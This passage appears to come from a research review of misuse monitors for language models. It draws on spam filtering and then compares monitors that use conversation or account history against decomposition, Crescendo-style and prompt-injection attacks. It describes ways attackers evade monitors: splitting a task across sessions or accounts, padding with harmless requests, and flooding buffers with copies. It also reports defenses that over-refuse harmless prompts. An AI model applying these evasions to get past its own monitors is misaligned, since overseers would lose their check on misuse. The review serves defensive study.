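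Sending many test messages can be worthwhile for a spammer if the resulting word list gets enough spam delivered. In their paper on good words, Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable if the list gets 10 million messages through. But if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many.

Both analyses assume that the filter doesn't change during the tests and doesn't penalise the sender for them. Most of the test messages differ from one another by only a word or two, much like the near-copies in an attack on an image classifier, so a provider that kept a record of them could probably recognise the search. That record would be useful even if the filter classified each message only by its words.

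### Poisoning what the filter learns

Retraining a filter on the mail it receives also has a drawback, because anyone who can send it mail can influence what it learns. This is called *poisoning*.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by corrupting its training data. The user correctly labelled their attack messages as spam, but the messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. When SpamBayes retrained on them, it associated those words with spam and began to misclassify legitimate mail that contained them. Attack messages using 90,000 words from online discussion groups caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training set. A user whose filter makes that many mistakes will probably switch it off, which lets all the spam through.

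The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined. An attack of that size should be easy to notice, although a provider that counts only messages might miss it.

A narrower attack could block one message. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing a rival's name and products, so that the customer's filter learns to hide the rival's bid. When Nelson and colleagues guessed 30% of the words in each target message, 300 attack messages changed how SpamBayes classified 60% of the 20 targets.

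One defense tests each new message before learning from it. It trains small filters with and without the message, then rejects the message if including it causes many more errors on known mail. In a small trial, this caught every attack message that used a large vocabulary and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't recognise the narrower attack, because that attack harms only a message that hasn't arrived yet. Another defense adjusted the threshold as the scores shifted. This stopped SpamBayes from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but SpamBayes then labelled almost all the real spam "unsure".

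A misuse monitor that retrains on the requests it flags could face the same problem. For example, attackers could fill obviously harmful requests with ordinary laboratory terms until the monitor began to block honest biologists.

### Remembering who sent the mail

Spammers can easily change the wording of a message, so mail providers also kept records of senders. The simplest record is a *blocklist* of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) that have sent spam before. A mail server can check the list as soon as another machine connects and refuse the message without reading it, so disguising the text doesn't help a sender whose address is on the list.

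Remembering senders let spam filters catch a large share of spam with one lookup. *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* (Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, 2007) measured how much spam two leading blocklists covered, using two spam traps, which are domains set up to attract spam that have almost no real users. Addresses already on at least one of the lists sent 65% of the 384,521 spam messages at one trap and 90% of the 172,143 at the other.

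Spammers responded by changing addresses. They sent spam through *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers, and each computer sent only a little to any one domain. On a given day, about 10% of the addresses that sent spam to a group of 115 domains had never appeared there before. Most of the addresses that a blocklist eventually added had stayed off it for about two weeks, by which time a spam campaign may be over. Researchers call this pattern "low and slow". Like other distributed attacks, it leaves little evidence at any one address or recipient.

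Ramachandran and colleagues built SpamTracker, which identified senders by their behaviour instead of their addresses. It recorded which domains each address sent mail to during a six-hour window, and grouped addresses with similar targets. Computers in one botnet often use the same mailing list, so they tend to fall into the same group. SpamTracker could then flag a new address if its targets matched those of known spammers.

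In the test, SpamTracker gave high scores to 65 of 620 messages that a mail provider had accepted from senders who later appeared on a blocklist. Catching a tenth of what existing filters missed is useful, but the researchers could not establish a false positive rate because nobody knew which accepted messages were spam. A stricter threshold flagged about 5% of the accepted mail but only 10% of the mail the provider had rejected. Many senders wrote to only one of the monitored domains in a six-hour window, so SpamTracker had no pattern to compare. Spammers could also have copied the habits of ordinary senders or slowed down to outlast the window, though either would have meant sending less spam.

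In *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2009) come closer to measuring how much remembering senders helps. Their system uses facts such as the sender's network, the distance between sender and recipient, and how close the sender's address is to those of other mail senders, but never the text of the message. They trained it on three days of traffic from a commercial filtering service and tested it on the next day, repeating this ten times. The table shows the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flagged when set to catch 70% of spam.

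| What SNARE used | False positive rate per message |
|---|---|
| The first packet of data from the sender | 0.44% |
| The packet and the size and recipients of the message | 0.29% |
| All of this and 24 hours of history | 0.20% |
| The same, but only for addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

Adding a day of history cut false positives by about a third. The gain was modest partly because even the first row draws on the history of other senders, such as the neighbours of a new address. SNARE did badly on senders it had not seen before, as the last row shows. Their missing history is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since SNARE did far better on senders in general from a single packet. New addresses seem to be harder to judge for other reasons too, so legitimate new senders are wrongly flagged more often.

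Remembering good senders also helped. When Hao and colleagues exempted the networks hosting the good senders that SNARE most often mistook for spammers, the false positive rate fell to 0.14%.

These rates were tolerable because about 95% of the messages in the test were spam. Out of a million messages, SNARE would correctly flag about 665,000 and wrongly flag about 100. Applied per user to the first section's example of ten attackers among a million users, the same rates would mean catching seven attackers and flagging about 2,000 innocent people.

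### Names that take time to build

IP addresses are a poor basis for judging a sender's reputation because spammers can replace them quickly, and honest senders may share a spammer's IP address or inherit it later. Mail providers have therefore moved much of their reputation tracking to domains, the part of an email address after the @ sign. To do this, they first needed a way to check that a message really comes from the domain it names.

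That check now has several parts. With *SPF*, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With *DKIM*, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient can verify with a key the domain's owner has published. *DMARC* links these checks to the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner specify how to handle messages that fail.

Authentication stops a spammer from using a bank's good reputation, so he has to build his own, but it does not show that a sender is honest. When SenderID, an earlier system, appeared in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating them correctly.

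Google's *Email sender guidelines*, for example, have required every sender to use SPF or DKIM since February 2024, with stricter rules for *bulk senders*, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began enforcing these rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

| Rule for bulk senders | If the sender breaks it |
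|---|---|
| Authenticate messages with both SPF and DKIM | Gmail rejects messages or files them as spam |
| Show readers a domain that matches the authenticated one | Gmail rejects messages or files them as spam |
| Keep users' spam reports below 0.3% | fewer messages reach the inbox, and Google won't help with delivery problems |
| Publish a DMARC record | Google won't help with delivery problems |
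| Offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail | Google won't help with delivery problems |

A reporting rate of 0.3% is 15 complaints per 5,000 messages, and Google says delivery already suffers above 0.1%. A sender who goes over 0.3% has to stay below it for seven days in a row before asking for help again.

The rules also block some easy ways for senders to escape their history. Gmail counts all of a domain's subdomains together, so a sender can't split a mailing among them to stay under the 5,000-message threshold. A domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, even if it later sends less. Gmail also limits the volume from each domain and IP address. Google advises senders to start with few messages and increase the number slowly, because a sudden jump from a sender with no history may lead to limits or a worse reputation. New domains are cheap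 to register, but a sender can't count on Gmail delivering a million messages from one on its first day.

The rules changed how people send mail. Google first required some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). After the bulk-sender rules, it fell by another 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024, according to tech360.tv (2024). Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024 (*Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, 2024).

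These figures measure authentication, not spam. Some of the missing messages came from honest companies that corrected their settings, and others presumably came from spammers who learned to authenticate their mail. More broadly, SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Google as saying that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If so, up to about 15 million still get through each day.

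### Why blocking most of it is enough

Spam is manageable even with 15 million failures a day because each message is worth so little to the sender. Let c be the cost of sending one message, p the share of messages that get through, and v the average profit from a delivered message before sending costs. Each delivered message costs the spammer c/p on average, so the business pays only while:

c/p < v

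Suppose a spammer earns 0.01 cents from each delivered message and spends 0.001 cents on each one he sends. Without a filter, he earns ten times what he spends. If a filter blocks 90% of his mail, he breaks even. If it blocks 99.9%, each delivered message costs him one cent, a hundred times what it earns.

Rules about domains raise c. A spammer who stays just under 5,000 messages a day from each domain needs about 2,000 domains to send 10 million messages a day. At $5 each, the domains cost $10,000, while the mailing earns at most $1,000 a day even if Gmail delivers everything. The domains therefore have to last at least ten days for the spammer to break even. If the provider blocks them within a week because of complaints, the spammer loses money even if the first messages get through.

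The same formula applies to someone who wants a language model's help with a serious crime, but v may be millions of times larger. Suppose one complete answer is worth $10,000 to him, each attempt costs $1, including a fresh account, and the monitor stops 99.9% of attempts. He can expect to spend about $1,000 per success, so the attack is still profitable for him, although the same filter would ruin any spammer. If the attempts are independent, he has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000.

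Email also has attackers who plan carefully, and rules about volume hardly affect them. A fraudster who writes one careful message to a company's accountant sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, attracts no complaints until the money is gone, and can authenticate his own domain.

Mail providers also get help from recipients that AI companies lack. Spam reaches people who didn't ask for it and can report it, and their reports give the filter a steady supply of fresh labels. A language model's answer goes to the person who asked for it, and an attacker won't report his own success. The victims of a decomposition attack can't report the requests either, because they never see them.

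A spammer is also less free to change what he sends. His message still has to sell something, however many innocent words he adds, and in Dalvi and colleagues' model he stops disguising it once the disguise would cost more than a delivery earns. In a decomposition attack, no single request has to contain the harmful purpose, so the attacker may have nothing to disguise.

The lessons from spam should therefore apply best to misuse that takes many requests. The false job applicants in the first section need help with many applications, and each new identity adds to the record of the account they use. An attacker who has to practise on the target model also needs many requests at first. Limiting how much a new account can do, and keeping a long record of what it has done, would make each success harder for both, as it did for spammers. Such a limit would hardly hinder an attacker who arrives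 with a finished plan and needs only a few answers, so a monitor would have to catch him from what he says in a single conversation.

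## Within one conversation, does reading the history catch more attacks?

An attacker who has a finished plan and needs only a few answers can fit the whole attack into one conversation. This is the easiest case for a stateful monitor, because it receives everything the attacker sends and doesn't have to work out which requests belong together. On recorded attacks, monitors usually catch more when they read the history. How much more depends heavily on how they use it, and a few monitors do worse with the history than without it.

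### Rereading the conversation at every turn

In the simplest design, a language model reads the whole conversation each time a new message arrives and judges whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed this *sequential monitor* in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email from its IT department, open an email account, and send the draft to the staff. Drafting the email is an ordinary office task on its own, but the four requests together look like preparation for stealing passwords.

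Rereading the conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, a stateless filter reads 20 messages in total, while a sequential monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. However, small models can do this monitoring. Pramod and colleagues tested a model with only 2 billion parameters, and its AUC on decomposition attacks was at least 0.90.

Yueh-Han Chen's group also built a test set, DecomposedHarm, by splitting harmful agent tasks into steps that each look harmless. Its agent portion contains 582 harmful and 583 benign sequences, and a typical harmful sequence has seven requests. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and a flag at or before that request counts as a success. A monitor can therefore get full credit for flagging the first message, before the user has asked for anything harmful.

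In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues turned these sequences into a larger benchmark that also measures when a monitor flags a transcript. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and the results of its actions. Of the benchmark's roughly 6,200 transcripts, 1,165 are the DecomposedHarm sequences, 582 mix harmless requests into the attacks, and 1,644 show the agent refusing. The other 2,828 involve *prompt injection*, in which text planted in an email or a web page gives the agent someone else's instructions.

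The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them on decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is the highest each monitor reached while flagging at most 10% of benign transcripts. The last column, explained below, shows how often the first flag came at the right time, using the best threshold for that measure within the same 10% limit.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag well timed |
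|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| The whole conversation | all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Passages that another model call picks out of the conversation | those passages | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Two of these monitors judge the agent's action and differ mainly in whether they read the history. The one that reads it missed 5.7% of attacks, while the other missed 21.6%. This is good evidence that reading the history helps, because both monitors used the same model, the same transcripts and the same limit on false positives.

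The monitor without history still caught 78.4%, probably because many steps in these attacks are harmful once an agent carries them out. For example, sending a fake email to a company's staff is an attack whatever came before. The decomposition attacks that Brown and colleagues tested produce only answers to harmless-looking questions, so a monitor without history would have less evidence of an attack.

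Detection also depends on what the monitor judges. On prompt injections, the monitor that judged all the tasks together had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance. The one that read the same history but judged the agent's action had an AUC of 0.985.

### Flags that come too early

Pramod and colleagues count a first flag as well timed if it falls inside the *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. That window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is ten messages long.

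The best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only 49.5% of the attacks, and this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. Choosing thresholds beforehand lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often when the agent was preparing for the attack but had not yet done anything directly harmful.

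An early flag still stops the attack, so these low scores don't mean that half the attacks succeed. They matter more for honest users, who may take the same preparatory steps and then do something harmless. Even when the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models.

An attacker can make preparatory steps harder to connect by putting unrelated requests between them. Yueh-Han Chen's group found that random harmless tasks made the attacks harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues copied the method for their 582 mixed transcripts, adding a harmless request to each gap between attack steps with probability one half.

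Showing a monitor more history does not necessarily solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it. Selecting the relevant passages first, as the monitor in the table's last row does, should also help, as long as the selecting model picks the ones that matter.

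### Judging the answer before the user gets it

How much an attacker learns depends on the model's answers as well as the attacker's questions. Two users can ask the same five questions about a chemical, and one may get general safety advice while the other gets working instructions. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that also reads the model's proposed answer before the user receives it.

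At each turn, TurnGate asks whether this answer would complete something harmful. The turn it looks for, t*, is:

t* = the first turn at which the earlier exchanges, the new request and the proposed answer together give a capable person enough to carry out the harmful goal

Blocking before t* may refuse someone who would never have gone further, and blocking after t* is too late.

To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with t* marked. They ran an attack program that tried different lines of questioning on GPT-5.2, abandoned those that made no progress, and stopped when an evaluator judged the answers sufficient. This produced 8,000 attack conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. Another 8,000 conversations used similar technical vocabulary for safe purposes.

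The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether to pass or block each answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing answers before t* and for blocking at t*. They penalized it for blocking early, missing t* or blocking a benign conversation. The table shows results on conversations about goals that were not in the training data.

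| Monitor | Benign conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 24.7% | 70.8% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's requests | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

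Every monitor in this table received the earlier turns, so the comparison does not measure how much the history helps. Access to the history was not enough on its own. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly every attack even with the full conversation, and GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% even when it could also read the answers. Training reduced the share of attacks that Qwen3-4B missed from 70.8% to 17.7% and also reduced false positives.

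TurnGate still blocked one benign conversation in six. These conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate for ordinary users would presumably be lower. But their goals differed from those of the attacks, which makes them easier to tell apart from attacks than true matched controls would be, so the test doesn't show what TurnGate would do with an honest chemist who needs the same answers as an attacker.

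Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, also found that training a monitor mattered more than giving it the conversation history. Three multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 83.3% of the time on average. Five ready-made monitors that read the whole dialogue and warned GPT-4.1 when they detected a risk only lowered this to between 66.0% and 79.3%. Training one of them, a small reasoning model, on 2,177 conversations with every turn labelled lowered the attacks' average success rate with that monitor from 79.3% to 40.7%.

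The average combines very different results. The trained monitor cut Crescendo's success rate from 88% to 18%, but it cut the rate for X-Teaming, the planning system described earlier, only from 100% to 90%. Kuo and colleagues don't name either attack among the example sources for their training data, so what the monitor learned carried over to one new attack much better than to the other. TurnGate had a similar problem with new subjects. It missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity.

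The model that answers the user can also learn to examine the history. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to look for signs of manipulation before each reply and to weigh an innocent explanation against a hostile one. Seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% without the training and 31.4% with the best alternative defense. The model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The training data included examples of five of the seven attacks, so the test was easier than one with only new attacks.

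Some of the benefit credited to memory may come from checking answers. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, built a monitor with separate checks on the purpose of the request, any authority the user claims, escalation over the whole conversation, and the proposed answer. Any one of the four checks can block the turn. The table shows attack success on two sets of 50 conversations, one from MHJ, the human-written jailbreaks, and the other from ActorAttack, which splits a forbidden goal into questions about related people and things.

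| Defense | MHJ | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% |
| Best filter judging one message at a time | 26% | 20% |
| All four checks | 14% | 2% |
| Without the escalation check | 16% | 4% |
| Without the answer check | 32% | 16% |

Removing the escalation check, which was designed to use the history, made little difference to attack success. The check mainly blocked attacks sooner, before the model had written an answer. Removing the answer check increased attack success far more. Each set had only 50 conversations, so a difference of 2 percentage points is a single attack, and Guida and colleagues had developed their prompts on some of the same conversations. Even so, the larger effect of the answer check is hard to explain by chance alone.

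### Combining a score from each turn

A monitor can use less compute by scoring each turn once and combining the scores. The method of combining them can determine whether memory helps at all.

Suppose a monitor averages the scores of all turns so far and raises an alarm at 0.7. If the eight turns of an escalating conversation score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, the final average is only 0.45. In the version that Corll analyzes, later turns count more, with weights rising steadily from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, but this raises the average only to 0.5. The monitor never raises an alarm, although a stateless filter with the same threshold would have caught the seventh turn. Memory makes this monitor worse because the low early scores pull down the average.

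A running total like *SafeDream*'s, which can't fall below zero, can catch the same conversation earlier. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 from each score before adding it, and raises an alarm at 0.6. The total stays at zero for three turns, then rises to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the alarm comes at the sixth turn, before any single score reaches 0.7. An attacker who keeps every turn at 0.3 or below would still avoid the alarm.

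Adding up scores across turns doesn't help if every turn scores zero. Corll's formula, described earlier, caught 90.8% of attacks built from known suspicious phrases and flagged 1.2% of benign conversations. It caught none of a set of Crescendo-style attacks written in innocent language, because its phrase matching found nothing in them.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine scores with language-model judgments of the history. For each turn, one model call rates the current request from 1 to 5. Another reads the whole conversation and judges whether it is moving toward harm. A third sometimes checks whether an answer the model has already given could help an attacker. The risk score for the current turn is:

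F = R + Λ × H, where Λ = 1 − (R − 1)/4 and H = √(αh² + βr²)

R is the rating of the current request. The terms h and r come from the previous turn's verdicts on the history and the answer. Each is a fixed positive number if its verdict was bad and zero otherwise. The constants α and β are their weights. If the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the system adds a penalty. It answers normally at a score of 2 or less, answers cautiously up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses every later request in the conversation.

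The factor Λ reduces the weight of the history as the current request becomes more obviously harmful, so this "decay" does not depend on how long ago something happened. If H is 2, a request rated 3 scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and is refused. Without the bad history, it would score 3 and get a cautious answer. A request rated 5 scores 5 with or without that history.

The researchers compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defenses that judge each turn separately. The table shows how often X-Teaming succeeded on HarmBench requests and how often the defended models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

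| Defense | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen | Harmless prompts refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 47.4% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 18.8% |

Removing the history analysis from THRD raised attack success on Llama from 1.6% to 26.1%, so this analysis accounts for much of THRD's protection against X-Teaming. Against Tempest, an attack that searches through branching conversations, PROACT and SAGE had already cut success to between 2.4% and 6.7%, so memory could add little.

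Ma and colleagues also tested whether the order of the turns matters. When they shuffled the history before analyzing it, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They conclude that the analysis uses the order of the turns. The success rate stayed low even with the shuffled history, so the content of the earlier turns is useful evidence even without their order.

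The refusal figures come from single prompts, so they don't measure how THRD treats honest users in long conversations, where one mistaken refusal blocks everything that follows. The extra model calls took about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one graphics card, which is too slow for most chat services.

THRD performed much worse when other researchers tested it. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced average attack success from 71.5% to 45.7% across four attacks and three models. X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B still succeeded 45.9% of the time, compared with the 1.6% Ma and colleagues reported. The two studies used different harmful requests, but such a large gap suggests that THRD's performance depends heavily on the test conditions.

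Guida and colleagues built their own version of THRD, without the check on answers. Attacks from MHJ succeeded 40% of the time, and the monitor blocked 22% of harmless prompts. With Granite Guardian, a safety classifier that judged each message separately, the same attacks succeeded 26% of the time, and 21% of harmless prompts were blocked. The missing check makes this an unfair test of the full THRD, but the results clearly show that a monitor with memory can perform worse than a good filter that reads one message at a time.

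### What happens as conversations get longer

A longer conversation gives the monitor more evidence of an attack, but also more harmless text around that evidence. Sheta and colleagues measured how this affects the detector described earlier, which checks how strongly a text pushes the model's parameters in a direction typical of harmful prompts. They compared the 537 MHJ conversations with 2,000 real chats of similar length.

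The detector worked best without memory of earlier turns. Its AUC was 0.81 when it scored each user turn separately and kept the highest score, 0.76 when it scored three turns at a time, and 0.74 when it scored all the turns joined together. At a false positive rate of 10% of conversations, recall fell from 50.8% for separate turns to 32.0% for the whole history. The drop in AUC was larger in conversations with at least seven user turns, from 0.86 for separate turns to 0.74 for the whole history.

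Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Harmless turns push the parameters in other directions, so joining them to a harmful turn weakens the signal. On successful Crescendo attacks, the AUC fell from 0.50 for separate turns to 0.32 for the whole history. At 0.32, the detector tended to rate the attacks as less harmful than ordinary chats. With Qwen2.5 7B as the underlying model, the whole history did slightly better than separate turns, but neither AUC exceeded 0.60.

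*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a detector that reads a model's internal activations. Attacks became easier to distinguish in later turns, and the detector did best with the full conversation. Removing the history and compressing the conversation into a single user message generally made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues also put all the user's turns into one text, without the model's answers, so the format may explain part of the drop in performance they found.

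Long conversations also create more opportunities for false alarms. Lin and colleagues saw this with a system that predicts whether a conversation will become harmful within the next three turns. In conversations of up to three turns, it flagged 79.4% of the harmful ones and 5.3% of the benign ones. In conversations of eight or more turns, it flagged 93.2% of the harmful ones and 19.3% of the benign ones.

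A company could raise the threshold as a conversation gets longer, but a patient attacker could then do more without being flagged. The company would also have to set its thresholds using real conversations. When Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold using benign chats written by a language model, the detector flagged 8.7% of those chats and 90.9% of real benign chats. The false positive rates for TurnGate and in Pramod's benchmark were also measured on benign conversations written at least partly by language models, so they could be misleading too.

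### Attackers who react to the monitor

Most of these tests used attackers who did not know about the monitor.

| What the attacker did | Tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the monitor judged fixed conversations | Pramod and colleagues; Sheta and colleagues; Corll; the main TurnGate test |
| Sent prepared requests to a live model | the main tests by Guida and colleagues |
| Ran existing attack methods against a defended model | Ma and colleagues; Kuo and colleagues; Miah and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
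| Changed course after each block | the live TurnGate test |
| Wrote attacks with full knowledge of the monitor | 20 attacks by Guida and colleagues |

Many existing attack methods change their next request after a refusal, so they partly adapt to a monitor even when the attacker doesn't know how it works. When Ma and colleagues turned off THRD's rule of refusing everything after the first refusal, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. The rule stops an attacker from recovering within a conversation, but the attacker can get around it by starting a new one.

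Guida and colleagues wrote 20 attacks to exploit particular weaknesses in their monitor's four checks, and the monitor stopped 18. The two that got through were decomposition attacks. Twenty attempts by the monitor's own designers are too few to show that it would withstand a determined outsider.

The live TurnGate test is more informative. When TurnGate blocked the attack program, the program went back to an earlier point in the conversation and tried another line of questioning. It reached its goal 26% of the time in one round of five attempts. With five rounds, it succeeded a little under 68% of the time, compared with about 77% against the strongest rival monitor that Shen and colleagues mention.

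The attacker may not have learned much from the blocks. If each round had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of five rounds would succeed 78% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase. TurnGate reads only the current conversation, so it could not use the earlier blocks as evidence against the attacker.

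## Can a monitor connect requests across sessions and accounts?

Unlike TurnGate, a monitor that keeps a history for each account can count earlier blocks and compare requests from different sessions.

Splitting an attack over several sessions also helps attackers get past the model's own refusals. *Magnet* tested two harmful tasks on nine models and changed only how the steps were delivered. A run counted as successful if it produced at least half of the components the task needed. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when one message contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came in successive turns, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session. Like a per-conversation monitor, the model cannot see the whole plan when the steps are split across sessions.

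### One history for each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested two ways of remembering a user's requests across sessions. With a *rolling window*, a language model rereads as many of the user's latest requests as it has room for, which they assumed to be about 30. This worked well when half of an attacker's requests were pieces of a harmful task. But an attacker can push each piece out of the window by sending 30 harmless requests after it.

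Their second design keeps a buffer of the user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they are. The version of Llama Guard 3 that they trained on attack pieces scores the prompts for harm. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the buffer from the most to the least suspicious prompt and decides whether the user is an attacker. If so, the service refuses all further requests from that user.

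The researchers simulated honest users and attackers, each with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. They measured AUC, as they had in their tests of single prompts, where attack pieces were hard to tell from harmless questions on the same subjects.

| Judge | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |

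The larger model gained five times as much from the buffer, although it was worse at judging single prompts. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to learn from the text it is given. A small safety classifier that can score one question may not be able to spot what thirty questions have in common.

Padding can no longer push a piece out of memory just by being more recent, but it still causes errors. The next table shows what share of flags were correct when the researchers set each monitor to catch 90% of its targets. (The paper lists the remaining flags as a "false positive rate", but they are a share of flags, not of innocent users.)

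| Harmful share of the attacker's prompts | Correct flags, single prompts | Correct flags, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

This contrast arises partly because adding harmless questions makes the prompts that a single-prompt filter must catch rarer, while the attacker still counts as one user. The buffer held up well by comparison, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong, too many for any company to close accounts on that basis.

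The buffer depends on harmful pieces scoring higher than the padding, but an AUC of 0.76 means that a harmless question on the same subjects outscores an attack piece 24% of the time. If an attacker hides four pieces among 396 such questions, about 95 of the questions will outscore a typical piece, and the buffer has only 30 places. Some pieces will still get in, but the judge will read them among many harmless questions that scored higher. Padding from unrelated subjects, such as recipes, should do much less damage.

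An attacker can also fill the buffer with copies. *Magnet* tests a similar design that keeps the 20 messages most like its descriptions of known attack components. On the main test, this design caught 72.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a judge that read each session separately, and about 95% of the flags were correct in both cases. The researchers then repeated the messages from one attack session many times. Up to 15 copies did not lower recall, but 20 or more lowered it from 59% to about 43% because the copies displaced other parts of the attack. Deleting exact duplicates would prevent this, but the attacker could reword each copy.

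*Magnet*'s own detector replaces the buffer with an inventory. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs. A language model reads the answers from each session and ticks off any components they contain, and the system combines the ticks from all of a user's sessions. It flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of the components for any one attack. Duplicates and harmless sessions can't remove a tick. The detector caught 75.0% of attacks in the main test, and between 62% and 73% in the test with copied messages.

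The inventory can detect only attacks the experts have thought of. It could also flag a web developer who builds a login page in March and a mailing script in May, since both are components of a phishing attack. The test's legitimate users came from ordinary chat logs and failed attacks, so the results don't show how many such developers it would flag.

A judge can do worse with a user's entire history than with a selection from it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios. In the harder set, a language model had rewritten some of the attacks so that no single session revealed them. When the judge read every message in order, its recall on this set was only about half its recall on the easier one, although the logs fitted comfortably into its context window. With a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked messages, the same judge kept its recall.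 The test is small and used only one family of models, but it agrees with the earlier finding that more history can be more distracting. Reading everything also creates a new risk, because fragments that look harmless in separate sessions can combine into an instruction to the judge.

All these monitors work only if the attacker stays with one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes effort and payment details, and may itself look unusual. That will deter some attackers, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that attempts to copy its models' abilities had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. To work against attackers with that many accounts, a monitor has to remember requests across accounts.

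### Grouping requests from many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues first built the attack they wanted to detect. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, was given the whole task and acted as supervisor. It split the task into narrow assignments, described them as ordinary engineering work, and gave them to GPT-5.2 agents that each started with an empty history. The supervisor then combined their results. As stand-ins for real attacks, the researchers used difficult exercises from hacking competitions and treated them as forbidden.

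The supervisor solved none of the ten tasks alone, but it solved 36.7% when it could hand out up to ten disguised assignments. Without the disguise it solved 40.0%, so hiding the purpose lowered its success rate only slightly. With up to twenty disguised assignments, it solved only 20.0%. Ten tasks are too few to determine the best number of assignments, but an attacker apparently can't keep cutting a complex task into smaller pieces without losing track of it. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor that read one agent's history at a time caught only about a fifth of these attacks, though it caught essentially all attacks that split a task within one conversation.

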